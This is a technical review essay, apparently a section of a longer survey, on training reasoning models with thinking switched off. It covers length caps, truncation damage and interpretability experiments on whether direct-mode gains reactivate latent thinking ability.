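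The standard error of an AIME difference is again about two points, so the small gain from thinking-off training is less certain than the large loss from ordinary training. After 100 steps of this longer run, the AIME 2025 score was half a point below where it started. Thinking-off training therefore left accuracy about the same, but it shortened responses by roughly a quarter on all four tests.

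The damage to the thinking mode seems to come from cutting long reasoning short rather than from leaving it unused. In ordinary training with a tight cap, the model writes long chains and is penalized for most of them. In thinking-off training, the model never writes a chain inside the think block, so training neither rewards nor penalizes one, and the thinking mode did not suffer the same damage.

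Both runs had the same length cap, but it would cut off far fewer direct answers than thinking responses. Before training, Qwen3-4B's direct answers to AIME 2025 averaged 5,500 tokens, a quarter of the length of its thinking responses. The runs therefore differ in how often the cap applied as well as in mode, which weakens the comparison. A cleaner experiment would match the share of cut-off answers, for example by setting a much lower cap in direct mode.

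The distilled 1.5B model comes closer to such a test. Its direct answers to AIME 2024 averaged 5,700 tokens before training, and the first cap on their length was only 2K tokens. By the end of that stage they averaged 1,600 tokens, so the cap had probably cut off many of them. The model's thinking-mode score on AIME 2024 still rose from 29.6% to 32.1%, so cutting off direct answers doesn't seem to damage the thinking mode the way cutting off thinking does.

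### When truncation does lasting damage

Other developers have trained reasoning models under length caps that cut off many answers, without seeing such losses. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a first training stage with an 8K-token cap, in which cut-off answers counted as wrong. The average response shrank from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400, but accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed about the same when the test allowed 32K tokens. Length and accuracy began to rise as soon as the developers raised the cap.

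*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that its 7B model got worse at first when its responses were capped at 8K tokens, then recovered after 1,000 to 2,000 steps as it learned to compress its reasoning. With a 16K cap, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps.

These results suggest that the damage depends on how tight the cap is and how long training continues. Skywork's cap was about two thirds of the average response length at the start, while Qwen3-4B's was less than a quarter of its average on AIME or BeyondAIME. Teams that want to avoid the problem set the cap well above the typical response length. According to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, one project set a cap of 24K for responses that settled at about 9K, and the original DAPO experiments used 16K for responses of about 5K.

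They also cast doubt on Xu and colleagues' claim that overly short caps do "irreversible" damage. Xu and colleagues trained for only 100 steps at 4K, so that run may have ended near the low point. When they raised the cap to 8K and then 16K, Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.0% to 42.3% and then 48.6%. After 220 steps in all, the score was still 20 points below where it started, but it was rising, and a longer run might have restored the rest.

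It is also unclear whether punishing the cut-off answers is what matters. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports that the Skywork team tried leaving such answers out of the calculation, but this did not help in later stages with longer caps. However, Skywork's model had lost little accuracy under its cap, so the change had little damage to prevent. The same experiment on Qwen3-4B with a 4K cap would be a much better test.

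### The full run and its controls

Thinking-off training improved Qwen3-4B's thinking mode over all three stages. The table compares this training with three versions of ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores are for thinking mode, and the hours are for Nvidia H20 chips.

| | Before training | Thinking-off, 4K → 8K → 16K | Ordinary, 4K → 8K → 16K | Ordinary, 32K | Ordinary, 32K, longer run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
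| AIME 2024 | 73.6 | 79.9 | 64.9 | 75.7 | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 68.3 | 70.6 | 48.6 | 67.0 | 71.5 |
| BeyondAIME | 43.4 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 43.6 | 46.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.8 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 56.3 | 56.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.9 | 57.0 | 51.0 | 52.5 | 54.3 |
| IFEval | 64.9 | 70.2 | 65.2 | 66.0 | 65.1 |
| **Average** | **60.3** | **63.8** | **52.9** | **60.2** | **62.0** |
| Training steps | – | 220 | 220 | 20 | 216 |
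| Chip hours | – | 1,790 | 1,930 | 1,900 | 15,700 |

The staged schedule can't be the source of the gain, because training with the same short caps and thinking on lowered the average by more than seven points. Xu and colleagues also trained with thinking off and a 16K cap from the start, which gave an average of 61.9. Rising caps therefore help a little, but the method doesn't depend on them. Most of the 1.9-point difference between the two schedules comes from IFEval and LiveCodeBench.

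The 32K control, which ended at 60.2, had the same computing time as thinking-off training. It completed only 20 training steps, compared with 220, because answers of up to 32K tokens take so much compute. The comparison shows that thinking-off training improves the model faster per chip hour, but 20 steps are too few to show what ordinary training can achieve.

The longer run is a better guide to that. After 216 steps, ordinary training averaged 65.6% on the three mathematics tests, and thinking-off training averaged 65.7%. Thinking-off training did better only on the other three tests. With about the same number of steps, the two methods therefore improved mathematical reasoning equally, but thinking-off training took about a ninth of the computing time. Training in direct mode was no worse for the model's performance in thinking mode than training in thinking mode was.

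Each result appears to come from a single training run, so part of any difference could be due to chance. The test settings matter less. When Xu and colleagues repeated the tests with a 32K limit, the gap widened, with the untrained model falling to 58.9 and the thinking-off model only to 63.3. This makes sense because the thinking-off model's responses are shorter and reach the limit less often.

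### Other models and other subjects

The method also worked on models that never had a direct mode. This table gives averages over the same six tests, again in thinking mode. The runs in the third and fourth columns used about the same computing time, and so did the runs in the last two.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Thinking-off training | Longer ordinary training | Thinking-off, then ordinary |
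|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 1.5B | 22.0 | 25.3 | 29.2 | 27.0 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 42.2 | 43.0 | 47.8 | 46.2 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3 | 60.2 | 63.8 | 62.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.8 | 66.9 | 67.8 | – | – |

The smaller distilled model trained with thinking off for 1,880 steps, many more than Qwen3-4B, yet its AIME 2024 score with thinking on rose from 29.6% to 40.1%. If disuse gradually weakened the thinking mode, that score should have fallen over a run this long.

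Some of the distilled models' gain probably comes from presenting answers better. On GPQA-Diamond, the 1.5B model went from 16.3%, which is worse than guessing, to 29.6%. Nearly all the improvement came in the first stage, which had a 2K cap and favored responses that reached a final answer. GPQA accounts for about 30% of the gain in each distilled model's average. The rest is harder to explain this way, because both models improved by five to eleven points on each of the two AIME exams.

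Qwen3-14B gained only one point, which could be noise, and it gained nothing from ordinary training. Xu and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for it. The model got more than 78% of its practice answers right, so only about 30% of the data was useful after questions with eight correct answers or none were discarded. Its thinking responses still shortened from 17,100 tokens to 14,100, while ordinary training lengthened them to 18,500.

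The researchers also applied the method to a thinking-only model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 84.7% to 89.0% and its six-test average from 68.7 to 70.6. This model has no ordinary-training control, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from leaving the thinking out.

All the training problems were mathematical, yet scores in other subjects mostly held or improved. Qwen3-4B gained 1.7 points on GPQA, 2.1 on LiveCodeBench and 5.3 on IFEval. The GPQA gain is within sampling error. The IFEval gain is larger but odd, because the score was still at its starting level after two stages and then rose by more than five points in the third. The other schedules did not produce this gain, and their final IFEval scores were 64.5 and 66.0. The safest conclusion is that training on mathematics in direct mode did not damage thinking in other subjects.

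### Adding ordinary training afterwards

Thinking-off training was intended as a first stage, and the last column of the table shows the results of using it that way. Training with thinking off and then on beat ordinary training alone by 2.5 to 3.7 points for the same computing time. This suggests that the first stage did not damage the ability to learn from long reasoning in the second.

The second stage also took less compute per step, because the model wrote shorter practice responses. When ordinary training started from the untouched 1.5B model, responses averaged over 9,000 tokens at first and about 7,500 later. When it followed thinking-off training, they averaged 6,000 at first and stayed below 7,000.

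The second stage, ordinary training, helped more when the test allowed longer reasoning. It raised Qwen3-4B's AIME 2025 score from 70.6% to 76.0% with a 48K-token limit, but only from 69.5% to 70.8% with a 32K-token limit. The first stage had shortened the model's chains of reasoning, and the second seems to have taught it to use very long ones.

### Whether checking habits explain the gain

Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the improvement. The model may learn to check its work in direct answers and carry that habit into the think block, and the changes to its weights may come to resemble those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

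To study how the 1.5B model checks its work, they split its responses into steps at line breaks and calculated the share of steps that contained phrases such as "wait", "let me check" or "verifying". They did this for direct answers to the training problems and for thinking responses to AIME 2025. In both modes, the share fell quickly during the first stage, rose steadily in the second and rose sharply in the third.

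The matching curves show that training in one mode changes behaviour in the other, but not that checking caused the gain in accuracy. The token cap rose at the same points in training, and a higher cap would allow more checking in direct answers whether or not checking improved accuracy. The model's thinking-mode score on AIME 2025 also rose most, by 3.9 points, in the first stage, when checking became rarer. It rose by only 1.5 and 2.4 points in the later stages, when checking became more common. Dropping pointless checks may even have helped at first. A direct test would be to train a model on direct answers without checking phrases and see whether its thinking-mode score still improved.

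To compare the weights, the researchers subtracted the original weights from the trained ones and measured the angle between the changes from the two kinds of training. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2) = \frac{\Delta_1 \cdot \Delta_2}{\lVert \Delta_1 \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_2 \rVert}$$

The similarity measure is 1 if the weight changes from two training runs point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. As thinking-off training continued, its changes grew steadily more similar to those of the finished ordinary run in nearly all layers. They matched the end of that run better than an earlier point in it. A two-dimensional projection of the weights shows thinking-off training taking a wider path and ending near the ordinary run.

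This similarity helps explain why direct practice doesn't ruin the thinking mode, since ordinary training on the same model doesn't ruin it either. But some similarity is unsurprising because both runs started from the same weights and used the same problems and algorithm. The researchers don't report the similarity between two ordinary runs with different random seeds, which would show how much to expect. The projection is weaker evidence because models that look close together in two dimensions can be far apart in the full space of weights. Similar changes also would not by themselves explain why one method scored higher.

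The length of the visible answer after the think block is a simpler measurement and gives better evidence that the thinking mode kept its form. When the 1.5B model thought before answering, this length stayed at 500 to 580 tokens throughout training, even though direct answers changed greatly in length. The model had not begun to reason a second time in the answer after reasoning in the think block.

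### Reasoning that moves into the visible answer

In these experiments, the model still has plenty of room to reason in direct mode. The table gives figures for Qwen3-4B in both modes at each of the three stages, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, BeyondAIME and GPQA-Diamond.

| After | Thinking: accuracy | Thinking: tokens | Direct: accuracy | Direct: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.5% | 18,600 | 25.8% | 4,800 |
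| 4K stage | 60.8% | 13,800 | 36.5% | 3,000 |
| 8K stage | 61.7% | 13,700 | 50.1% | 6,100 |
| 16K stage | 63.9% | 15,300 | 60.0% | 9,900 |

Direct answers first became shorter under the 4K cap and then more than tripled in length. By the end, they averaged 12,700 tokens on AIME 2025, and thinking responses' lead in accuracy had shrunk from 35 points to four. The model was in effect reasoning at length outside the think block. Zhu and colleagues, who studied similar training, argue that such gains come largely from reactivating abilities the thinking mode already had.

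With thinking switched off, the model still practised long mathematical reasoning in its visible answers, and it kept this ability when it went back to using the think block. Most of the thinking mode's gain came in the last stage, when direct answers were longest. This is consistent with the idea that the thinking mode benefited from practice at long reasoning, wherever the model wrote it.

The 4K stage comes closest to a test of short answers. Direct answers averaged 3,000 tokens across the four tests, and 1,500 on GPQA alone, while thinking accuracy held steady. But 3,000 tokens is several pages of working, and the stage lasted only 100 steps. The experiment doesn't show whether thinking accuracy would hold if the model had to give its direct answers in one sentence.

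### Training after a claim that thinking is finished

In *When to Continue Thinking* (May 2025), Zhang, Ruan and colleagues suppressed thinking by ending every training prompt with the sentence "Okay, I have finished thinking." They trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B and 7B models with a cap of 24K tokens. Their method, Adaptive Self-Recovery Reasoning, reduces the reward for long answers only when the model already solves a question reliably, which in the strictest setting means that every answer to it is correct.

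The researchers developed the method after noticing that the sentence meant to stop the model's reasoning often fails to do so. Before training, the model resumed thinking in its visible answer on 43% of AIME 2024 attempts but only 9% of MATH500 attempts. The resumed reasoning helped it solve more problems. With 256 attempts per problem, the model solved 73% of AIME 2024 problems at least once, but only 47% when the researchers excluded attempts in which it had resumed thinking.

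Training strengthened this tendency on hard problems. The trained 7B model resumed thinking on 81.5% of attempts at AIME problems, but on only 0.3% of attempts at the much easier GSM8K problems. It scored 58.1% on AIME with an average of 11,281 tokens, compared with 52.3% and 13,188 tokens for the original model in thinking mode. On GSM8K, it was about as accurate as the original but used 243 tokens instead of 1,432.

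When a problem was hard enough, the model had learned to ignore the sentence telling it to skip thinking. As in thinking-off training with an empty think block, rewarding correct answers made the reasoning reappear in another place. All the published scores for the trained models were measured with that sentence in the prompt, so they do not show whether the ordinary thinking mode became better or worse.

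### Practising thoughts and testing without them

In *Efficient Reasoning via Thought-Training and Thought-Free Inference*, Wu, Cao and colleagues (November 2025) did the reverse. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models only on examples with full think blocks, covering 100,000 mathematics problems, and then tested them in direct mode. The table shows their results for Qwen3-8B alongside those of two other methods that fine-tune on shorter reasoning. A problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct, out of 4 for MATH500 and 16 for AIME.

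| Version of Qwen3-8B | MATH500: solved | MATH500: tokens | AIME 2024: solved | AIME 2024: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, thinking | 98.0% | 4,894 | 80.0% | 13,173 |
| Untrained, direct | 93.2% | 1,096 | 50.0% | 3,581 |
| Trained on full thoughts, direct | 96.6% | 1,358 | 76.6% | 7,961 |
| Trained on compressed thoughts (CoT-Valve) | 93.2% | 764 | 53.3% | 1,916 |
| Trained on long and short thoughts (LS-Mixture) | 96.9% | 3,735 | 80.0% | 13,091 |

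Training on examples that included thoughts greatly improved the model's direct answers to AIME problems. Wu and colleagues also trained on the same examples with the thoughts removed, leaving only the final answers. The resulting model solved 91.2% of MATH500 in direct mode, less than before training, so the benefit came from the reasoning in the examples.

The model wrote down more of its reasoning in direct mode, although much less than in thinking mode. Direct answers to AIME problems more than doubled in length, and words such as "wait", "check" and "however" became more than seven times as frequent, rising from 4.6 to 34.4 per problem. These changes suggest a simpler explanation for the result than that of Wu and colleagues, who describe it as internalised reasoning that the model carries out silently. On MATH500, where answers grew by only a quarter, some of the gain might come from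 better reasoning per token.

The gap is larger when models are scored on their average attempt instead of their best. By this measure, the 4B model's trained direct mode was still 30 to 37 points behind the original thinking mode on the harder tests. The gap was smaller for larger models.

Training a model in either mode evidently improves its performance in the other. This is easier to explain if both modes use the same reasoning ability and differ mainly in how much reasoning the model writes out. But Wu and colleagues compare their results with the untrained models' thinking mode and report no thinking-mode scores after training, so their experiment doesn't show how training affected long reasoning.

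### Fine-tuning on shortened reasoning

The last two rows of the table cover training on examples with shorter thinking. CoT-Valve, which uses compressed chains of reasoning, reduced Qwen3-8B's output on AIME to 1,916 tokens, but accuracy fell to 53.3%, barely above the untrained direct mode. LS-Mixture, which combines long and short chains, left both length and accuracy on AIME almost unchanged.

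Compressed examples end with an answer, unlike responses that a token cap cuts off, but they still seem to teach the model to finish early on problems that need more work. Results with the mixture suggest that keeping some full-length chains in the data prevents this. This agrees with the finding from thinking mode fusion that the number of thinking examples matters most.

The comparison is loose because each method used its own dataset, so the examples also differed in their problems, number and quality. A fair test would give the same model the same problems with full and with shortened reasoning. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, built a suitable set-up for the OpenThoughts project, which prepares public training data. In each experiment they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and varied one step of the data preparation. This design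 can isolate the effect of reasoning length.

### Training both modes under a short cap

In January 2026, Lai and Nissim combined several of these ideas in *TACLer*. They trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model in both modes under an 8K cap. In the first stage, they left out every problem the model could not finish within the cap, and they added these harder problems back in two later stages.

Under this cap, the model's thinking-mode score rose from 27.7% to 42.1% on AIME 2024 and from 21.5% to 30.8% on AIME 2025, while its responses became 43% shorter on average over four tests. A version that trained on all the problems from the start, including those it could not finish, reached 37.5% and 27.5%. Its lower scores are consistent with cut-off reasoning doing harm, but the differences are only slightly larger than the sampling noise. That version still gained 9.8 and 6.0 points over the original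 model, so an 8K cap is not very harmful for a model whose AIME responses average about 12,000 tokens.

Lai and Nissim also trained a version in direct mode only for the 280 steps of the first stage. On AIME 2024, its direct answers averaged 8,380 tokens, up from 4,689 before training, and its score rose from 14.8% to 32.1%. The version trained in both modes averaged 5,882 tokens in its direct answers and scored 25.6%. Lai and Nissim suggest that a model with no thinking stage compensates by writing longer answers, as Qwen3-4B did in the later stages of thinking-off training. They report only direct-mode results for this version, so we can't tell whether direct-only training preserved the model's thinking.

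## New reasoning skill or reactivated thinking

Thinking-off training can more than double a hybrid model's accuracy in direct mode, and much of that gain seems to come from reasoning the model could already do in thinking mode. The best evidence comes from experiments that edit a trained model's weights or activations. Estimates of how much of the gain comes from reactivating this reasoning range from roughly 40% to 80%, depending on the method. However, reactivation in direct mode does not explain why thinking mode also improved in Xu and colleagues' experiments, and the most detailed study of reactivation reports no thinking-mode scores after training.

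### Answering after a dummy thinking stage

In April 2025, Ma, He and colleagues tested how well a reasoning model performs when it skips its thinking stage, in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*. They mainly used DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which always thinks before it answers. They filled its think block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", and let the model write its solution from there. For comparison, they ran the same model with normal thinking, and a Qwen chat model of the same size and design that had no training in long reasoning.

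They scored the models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes n attempts and c are correct, the estimate for that problem is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

On two sets of theorem-proving tasks, the model did as well with the dummy block as with normal thinking at every number of attempts tested, while writing less than a third as much. On contest mathematics and programming, it did worse with the dummy block on single attempts, but the gap narrowed with more attempts and had closed by 16 or 64, depending on the test. The chat model stayed far behind on AIME and LiveCodeBench, so many attempts alone don't make up for missing training in long reasoning.

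This pattern suggests that the direct prompt hides the ability without removing it. A model that solves a problem in only 5% of direct attempts has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. GRPO gives a rare success in a group a large advantage, so reinforcement learning can make the solution more likely, which it couldn't do if the ability were gone and there were no successes to reward.

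Some of those successes probably still involved thinking. When Zhang, Ruan and colleagues gave almost the same sentence to smaller distilled models, the models often resumed thinking on hard problems. This weakens the claim that thinking is unnecessary but supports the idea that the ability is only hidden, since it can return on its own.

Ma and colleagues also compared the two prompts under equal token limits. With 700 tokens per answer on AMC 2023, an easier contest than AIME, the dummy block scored 51.3% and normal thinking scored 28.9%. Software stopped the model at the limit and forced a final answer, so the low score for normal thinking mostly reflects the interruption of long reasoning.

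### Training three Qwen3 models in direct mode

Zhu and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether training in direct mode teaches new reasoning or brings back this hidden ability. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B with GRPO on mathematics problems, with an empty think block in every prompt. Each round used 256 questions with five answers per question, and the main results come from the model after 67 rounds. They tested on the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two answers per problem and up to 32,768 tokens per answer.

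The 8B model's direct accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, but its answers also became longer and contained more reflection words. To find out how far the model had moved towards thinking mode, the researchers used two measures besides length and word counts.

The first uses the original model, π₀, as a judge. It reads a finished answer y twice, once after the thinking prompt p<sub>T</sub> with the think block open, and once after the direct prompt p<sub>N</sub>. The answer's score is the difference between its log-probabilities in the two readings, divided by its number of tokens, n:

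$$s(y) = \frac{1}{n}\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid p_T)}{\pi_0(y \mid p_N)}$$

A higher score means that the text looks more like something the original model would write while thinking. The think win rate is the chance that a trained model's answer y scores higher than one of the original model's direct answers y′, with ties counting half:

$$\text{win rate} = \Pr[s(y) > s(y')] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s(y) = s(y')]$$

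It starts at 50% by construction, and the original model's own thinking scores 100%.

The second measure uses the activations at the middle layer, averaged over a fixed set of texts. Let **v** be the difference between the original model's activations after the thinking prompt and after the direct prompt. Let **δ** be the change that training makes to the activations after the direct prompt. The activation shift is

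$$\alpha = \frac{\langle \boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{v}\rangle}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}$$

so 0 means no movement towards thinking mode and 1 means movement by the full distance between the modes. The text is the same in every case, which rules out the possibility that the activations differ only because the model is reading different words.

| Model | Tokens per direct answer | Reflection words per direct answer | Think win rate after training | Activation shift after training | Original accuracy in thinking mode |
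|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 94% | 0.56 | 74% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 86% | 0.40 | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 84% | 0.21 | 43% |

All three models moved towards thinking mode on every measure. The win rate overstates this shift because it measures how often an answer scores higher, not by how much. For the 8B model, the average scores of thinking text and direct text differ by only about 0.08, so a slight change in wording can win most comparisons. The 1.7B model reached a win rate of 84% with only two more reflection words per answer.

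The activation shift is more informative, but it leaves out part of the change. In the 8B model, training also moved the activations perpendicular to **v**, by 0.58 times the distance between the modes. The cosine similarity between **δ** and **v** is 0.70, which is high in 4,096 dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular. But because of the perpendicular movement, training may also have changed something besides the mode.

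### Scaling up the weight change

A trained model could come to resemble thinking mode and owe its accuracy to something else. Zhu and colleagues therefore intervened in the 8B model in several ways, starting with its weights. If W₀ stands for the original weights and ΔW for what training added, they tested models with weights

$$W_0 + c\,\Delta W$$

for multipliers c above 1, with no further training. If the update points towards thinking mode, exaggerating it should make the model think more. The table gives a selection of the results, all with the direct prompt.

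| Training rounds | Multiplier c | Accuracy | Tokens per answer | Answers that finish | Answers with a closing think tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 19.4% | 3,500 | 100% | 0% |
| 15 | 7 | 68.3% | 18,900 | 68% | 19% |
| 67 | 1 | 42.8% | 7,700 | 100% | 0% |
| 67 | 2 | 69.4% | 14,200 | 90% | 19% |
| 67 | 3 | 72.2% | 19,200 | 82% | 51% |
| 67 | 5 | 41.7% | 28,400 | 34% | 41% |

After 15 rounds of training, the model was barely more accurate than at the start. Multiplying the small change in its weights by seven raised accuracy to 68% without any further training. A training run this short is unlikely to have taught the model that much mathematics. It is much more likely that the update points towards an ability the model already had.

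The closing think tags support this, because the exaggerated models used them to end a stage of thinking even though the direct prompt had already closed the think block. The reward doesn't depend on the tag, and the original model never wrote one in 1,260 direct answers. The exaggerated models wrote it in 443 answers, exactly once in each, typically 91% of the way through, compared with 92% in the original model's thinking mode. The text after the tag tends to begin like an ordinary final answer.

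Zhu and colleagues also point out that no multiplier raised accuracy above the original thinking mode's 74%. This is weaker evidence. The best score is based on 180 answers, so the standard error of its difference from thinking mode could be as large as 3.7 points. At that setting, 18% of the answers ran out of tokens, and some might have been correct with a higher limit. But the researchers searched for the best multiplier on the test problems themselves, which tends to inflate the top score.

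### Swapping eight dimensions of the activations

The second intervention tests whether the trained model's accuracy depends on the part of its activations that separates the two modes. For each layer, Zhu and colleagues picked eight directions out of 4,096. One was the average difference between the original model's activations after the thinking and direct prompts, and the other seven captured most of the remaining variation in that difference. They found these directions using only the original model and training questions.

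Then they ran two models side by side on the same text. One model, the target, writes the answer, and the other, the source, reads every token the target writes. At each token and every layer except the last, the researchers replace the target's activations h with

$$h_{\text{target}} + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

where the columns of Q are the eight directions. The formula overwrites the target's values along those directions and leaves the rest alone.

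In this experiment, the trained model scored 41.1% and the original 18.9%, a gain of 22.2 points. Replacing the trained model's values along the eight directions with the original's lowered its accuracy to 24.4%, which removed 75% of the gain, and shortened its answers from 7,000 tokens to 4,200. The reverse replacement raised the original model's accuracy to 30.0%, which reproduced half of the gain.

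| Directions swapped | Share of gain removed | Share of gain transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the modes | 75% | 50% |
| Eight along which direct-mode activations vary most | 22% | 25% |
| Eight chosen at random | −3% | 10% |

The removal result is fairly solid. The researchers chose their main comparison in advance, and removing the eight mode directions lowered accuracy by 11.7 points more than removing the directions of greatest variation did, with a standard error of at most about five points. The transfer result is less certain because the corresponding difference is only 5.6 points.

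Swapping only the average difference between the thinking and direct modes removed 22% of the gain, so the modes differ in several ways that a single direction only partly captures.

Swapping random directions has little effect, which is expected because they capture little of what training changed. A stricter control would swap eight directions along which training strongly changed the activations but which are unrelated to the mode.

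### How attention to the empty think block holds the model in direct mode

The two prompts differ only in the four tokens of the empty think block. Those four tokens can affect later ones only through attention, which consists of many units called heads, each giving its own weights to the earlier tokens. Zhu and colleagues measured how much weight each head puts on the empty block while the model processes a direct answer. About 90% of heads put less than 1% of their attention there, and only five to seven heads in each model put 10% or more.

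They then cut these connections. For a chosen set of heads, they set the attention from the answer to the empty block to zero and left the prompt unchanged. Besides the activation shift, they measured how closely the model's next-token predictions came to match thinking mode:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}(p_T \parallel p_X)}{\mathrm{KL}(p_T \parallel p_N)}$$

KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here p<sub>T</sub> and p<sub>N</sub> are the original model's predictions in thinking and direct mode, and p<sub>X</sub> its predictions after the cut. R is 0% if the cut has no effect and 100% if the predictions match thinking mode exactly. The results for the untrained Qwen3-8B were:

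| Heads cut off from the empty block | Activation shift | R |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,152 | 1.11 | 89% |
| The 5% that attend to it most | 0.78 | 72% |
| The 1% that attend to it most | 0.59 | 53% |
| A random 5% | 0.03 | 3% |

Fewer than 60 heads therefore carry most of the signal that keeps the model in direct mode. The two smaller models gave similar results for the top 5%.

The same heads also carry much of the change that training makes. The researchers replaced one head's output in the original model with that head's output in the trained model, and repeated this for hundreds of heads. In Qwen3-8B, a single head in layer 18 produced 44% of the trained model's activation shift by itself. It puts 25% of its attention on the empty block, more than all but one other head. At every model size, the three heads with the largest effects were among the 5% that attend most to the block. (Percentages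 for different heads can't be added up, since their effects overlap and some are negative.)

Training seems to weaken the empty block's influence on the answer. In these tests, though, the models read recorded answers instead of writing their own, so the results show how the signal travels but not how much accuracy depends on it.

The measurements also help explain why one word can bring thinking back. The divergence between the two modes' predictions is 17 to 20 nats for the first token of the answer, but only 0.02 to 0.03 for an average later token. The empty block therefore strongly affects how an answer begins and only slightly affects each token after that. Yang and colleagues overrode its effect on the beginning by inserting "Okay" after the block.

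### Why a reward for correct answers favours thinking

The reward in this training depends only on the final answer, so something else must link the reward to thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues sampled 20 direct answers to each of 256 training questions from the original 8B model and divided them into groups of five, as GRPO would. They compared each answer's judge score with those of all the sampled answers. The typical win rate in these comparisons is 50%.

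| Correct answers in the group | Advantage of each correct answer | Win rate of correct answers | Win rate of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | 57.8% | 51.9% |
| 2 | +1.10 | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| 3 | +0.73 | 46.8% | 45.2% |
| 4 | +0.45 | 40.5% | 38.0% |

In the table, correct answers with larger advantages look more like thinking. Difficulty partly explains this, because groups with few correct answers usually come from harder questions, and the model writes more thinking-like text on those.

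The comparison within each row is more informative. In every row, correct answers look more like thinking than wrong ones, by 1.6 to 5.9 points, probably because a model that checks its work sometimes catches a mistake. GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, so each update contrasts correct and wrong answers to the same question, and differences between questions cancel out. The difference within each row is small, but training reinforces it repeatedly.

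To test the effect of this signal, the researchers took a single training step from the original model and measured how far its activations shifted towards thinking mode. The shift was +0.0075. Rewarding only the correct answers gave +0.0072 and penalising only the wrong ones gave +0.0057, so both parts of the signal push the model in the same direction. Shuffling the advantages within each group gave −0.0022 and reinforcing all answers equally gave +0.0006, so the push depends on which answers were correct. The shuffled result also gives a rough estimate of the noise, and the shift from the real signal is more than three times as large.

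### How much of the gain is reactivation

The study covers only one family of models, and its scaling and swapping experiments used only the 8B model. The test had 90 problems, and the models usually answered each one twice, so most accuracies are uncertain by a few points. The training was short and changed the weights only through low-rank adapters (LoRA), which may leave less room for new skills than full training would.

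A result in the study's appendix also suggests that the gain is more than a change of mode. The researchers pushed the original model's activations halfway towards thinking mode at one layer. It then used 12.4 reflection words per answer, about as many as the trained model, but scored 29% compared with the trained model's 43%. Training may have taught the model to use its reasoning better, or a constant push may be a crude way to reactivate thinking.

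Liu and Honavar make up for several of these limits. They also trained their three hybrid models, one of them from another family, in direct mode. Their GRPO runs did not use adapters and lasted 500 steps, and their test had 120 contest problems with 16 answers each. After training, they subtracted the model's movement along the thinking direction at one layer and measured how much accuracy it lost. If Y<sub>before</sub> and Y<sub>after</sub> are direct accuracy before and after training, and Y<sub>reversed</sub> is accuracy with that movement removed, the share of the gain that depends on it is

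$$\lambda = \frac{Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{reversed}}}{Y_{\text{after}} - Y_{\text{before}}}$$

| Model | Before training | After GRPO | Movement removed | Share λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 47.2% | 34.9% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.0% | 44.5% | 31.2% | 47% |
| MiniCPM4.1-8B | 18.0% | 43.6% | 30.4% | 52% |

Removing movement along other directions barely changed accuracy. Fine-tuning the two Qwen models on long reasoning examples gave shares of about 60%. Across all nine successful models, the shares ranged from 42% to 79%.

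All but one of these nine shares are lower than the 75% from swapping eight dimensions, probably because one direction at one layer captures less of the difference between the modes. The rest of the gain is therefore not necessarily new skill, and Liu and Honavar say it may include reactivation along directions they did not test. The shares could also overstate reactivation, because the edited models repeated themselves more often and some of the lost accuracy may be damage from the edit. This effect is probably small, since 91% of the loss remained when Liu and Honavar counted only answers that ended normally.

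Their experiment also gives better evidence of a ceiling on accuracy. Pushing the trained Qwen3-8B further towards thinking mode raised its direct accuracy from 47.2% to 55.3%, nearly matching the original thinking mode's 55.7%. A stronger push lowered it to 53.7%.

### What reactivation leaves unexplained

If training only made existing reasoning easier to reach in direct mode, the direct score should rise towards, but not above, the original thinking score, and the thinking score should stay the same. Xu and colleagues report the scores needed to check this for Qwen3-4B after thinking-off training.

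| Test | Original, thinking | Trained, direct | Trained, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.6% | 75.1% | 79.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 68.3% | 66.9% | 70.6% |
| BeyondAIME | 43.4% | 42.1% | 46.7% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 56.8% | 55.9% | 58.5% |

The first prediction holds. On all four tests, the trained direct mode scored within 1.5 points of the original thinking mode. The second prediction fails, because thinking mode improved on every test. Some of these gains are within sampling error, but the 6.3-point gain on AIME 2024 is not, and the distilled 1.5B model gained more. Thinking was already switched on in these tests, so reactivation cannot explain the gains.

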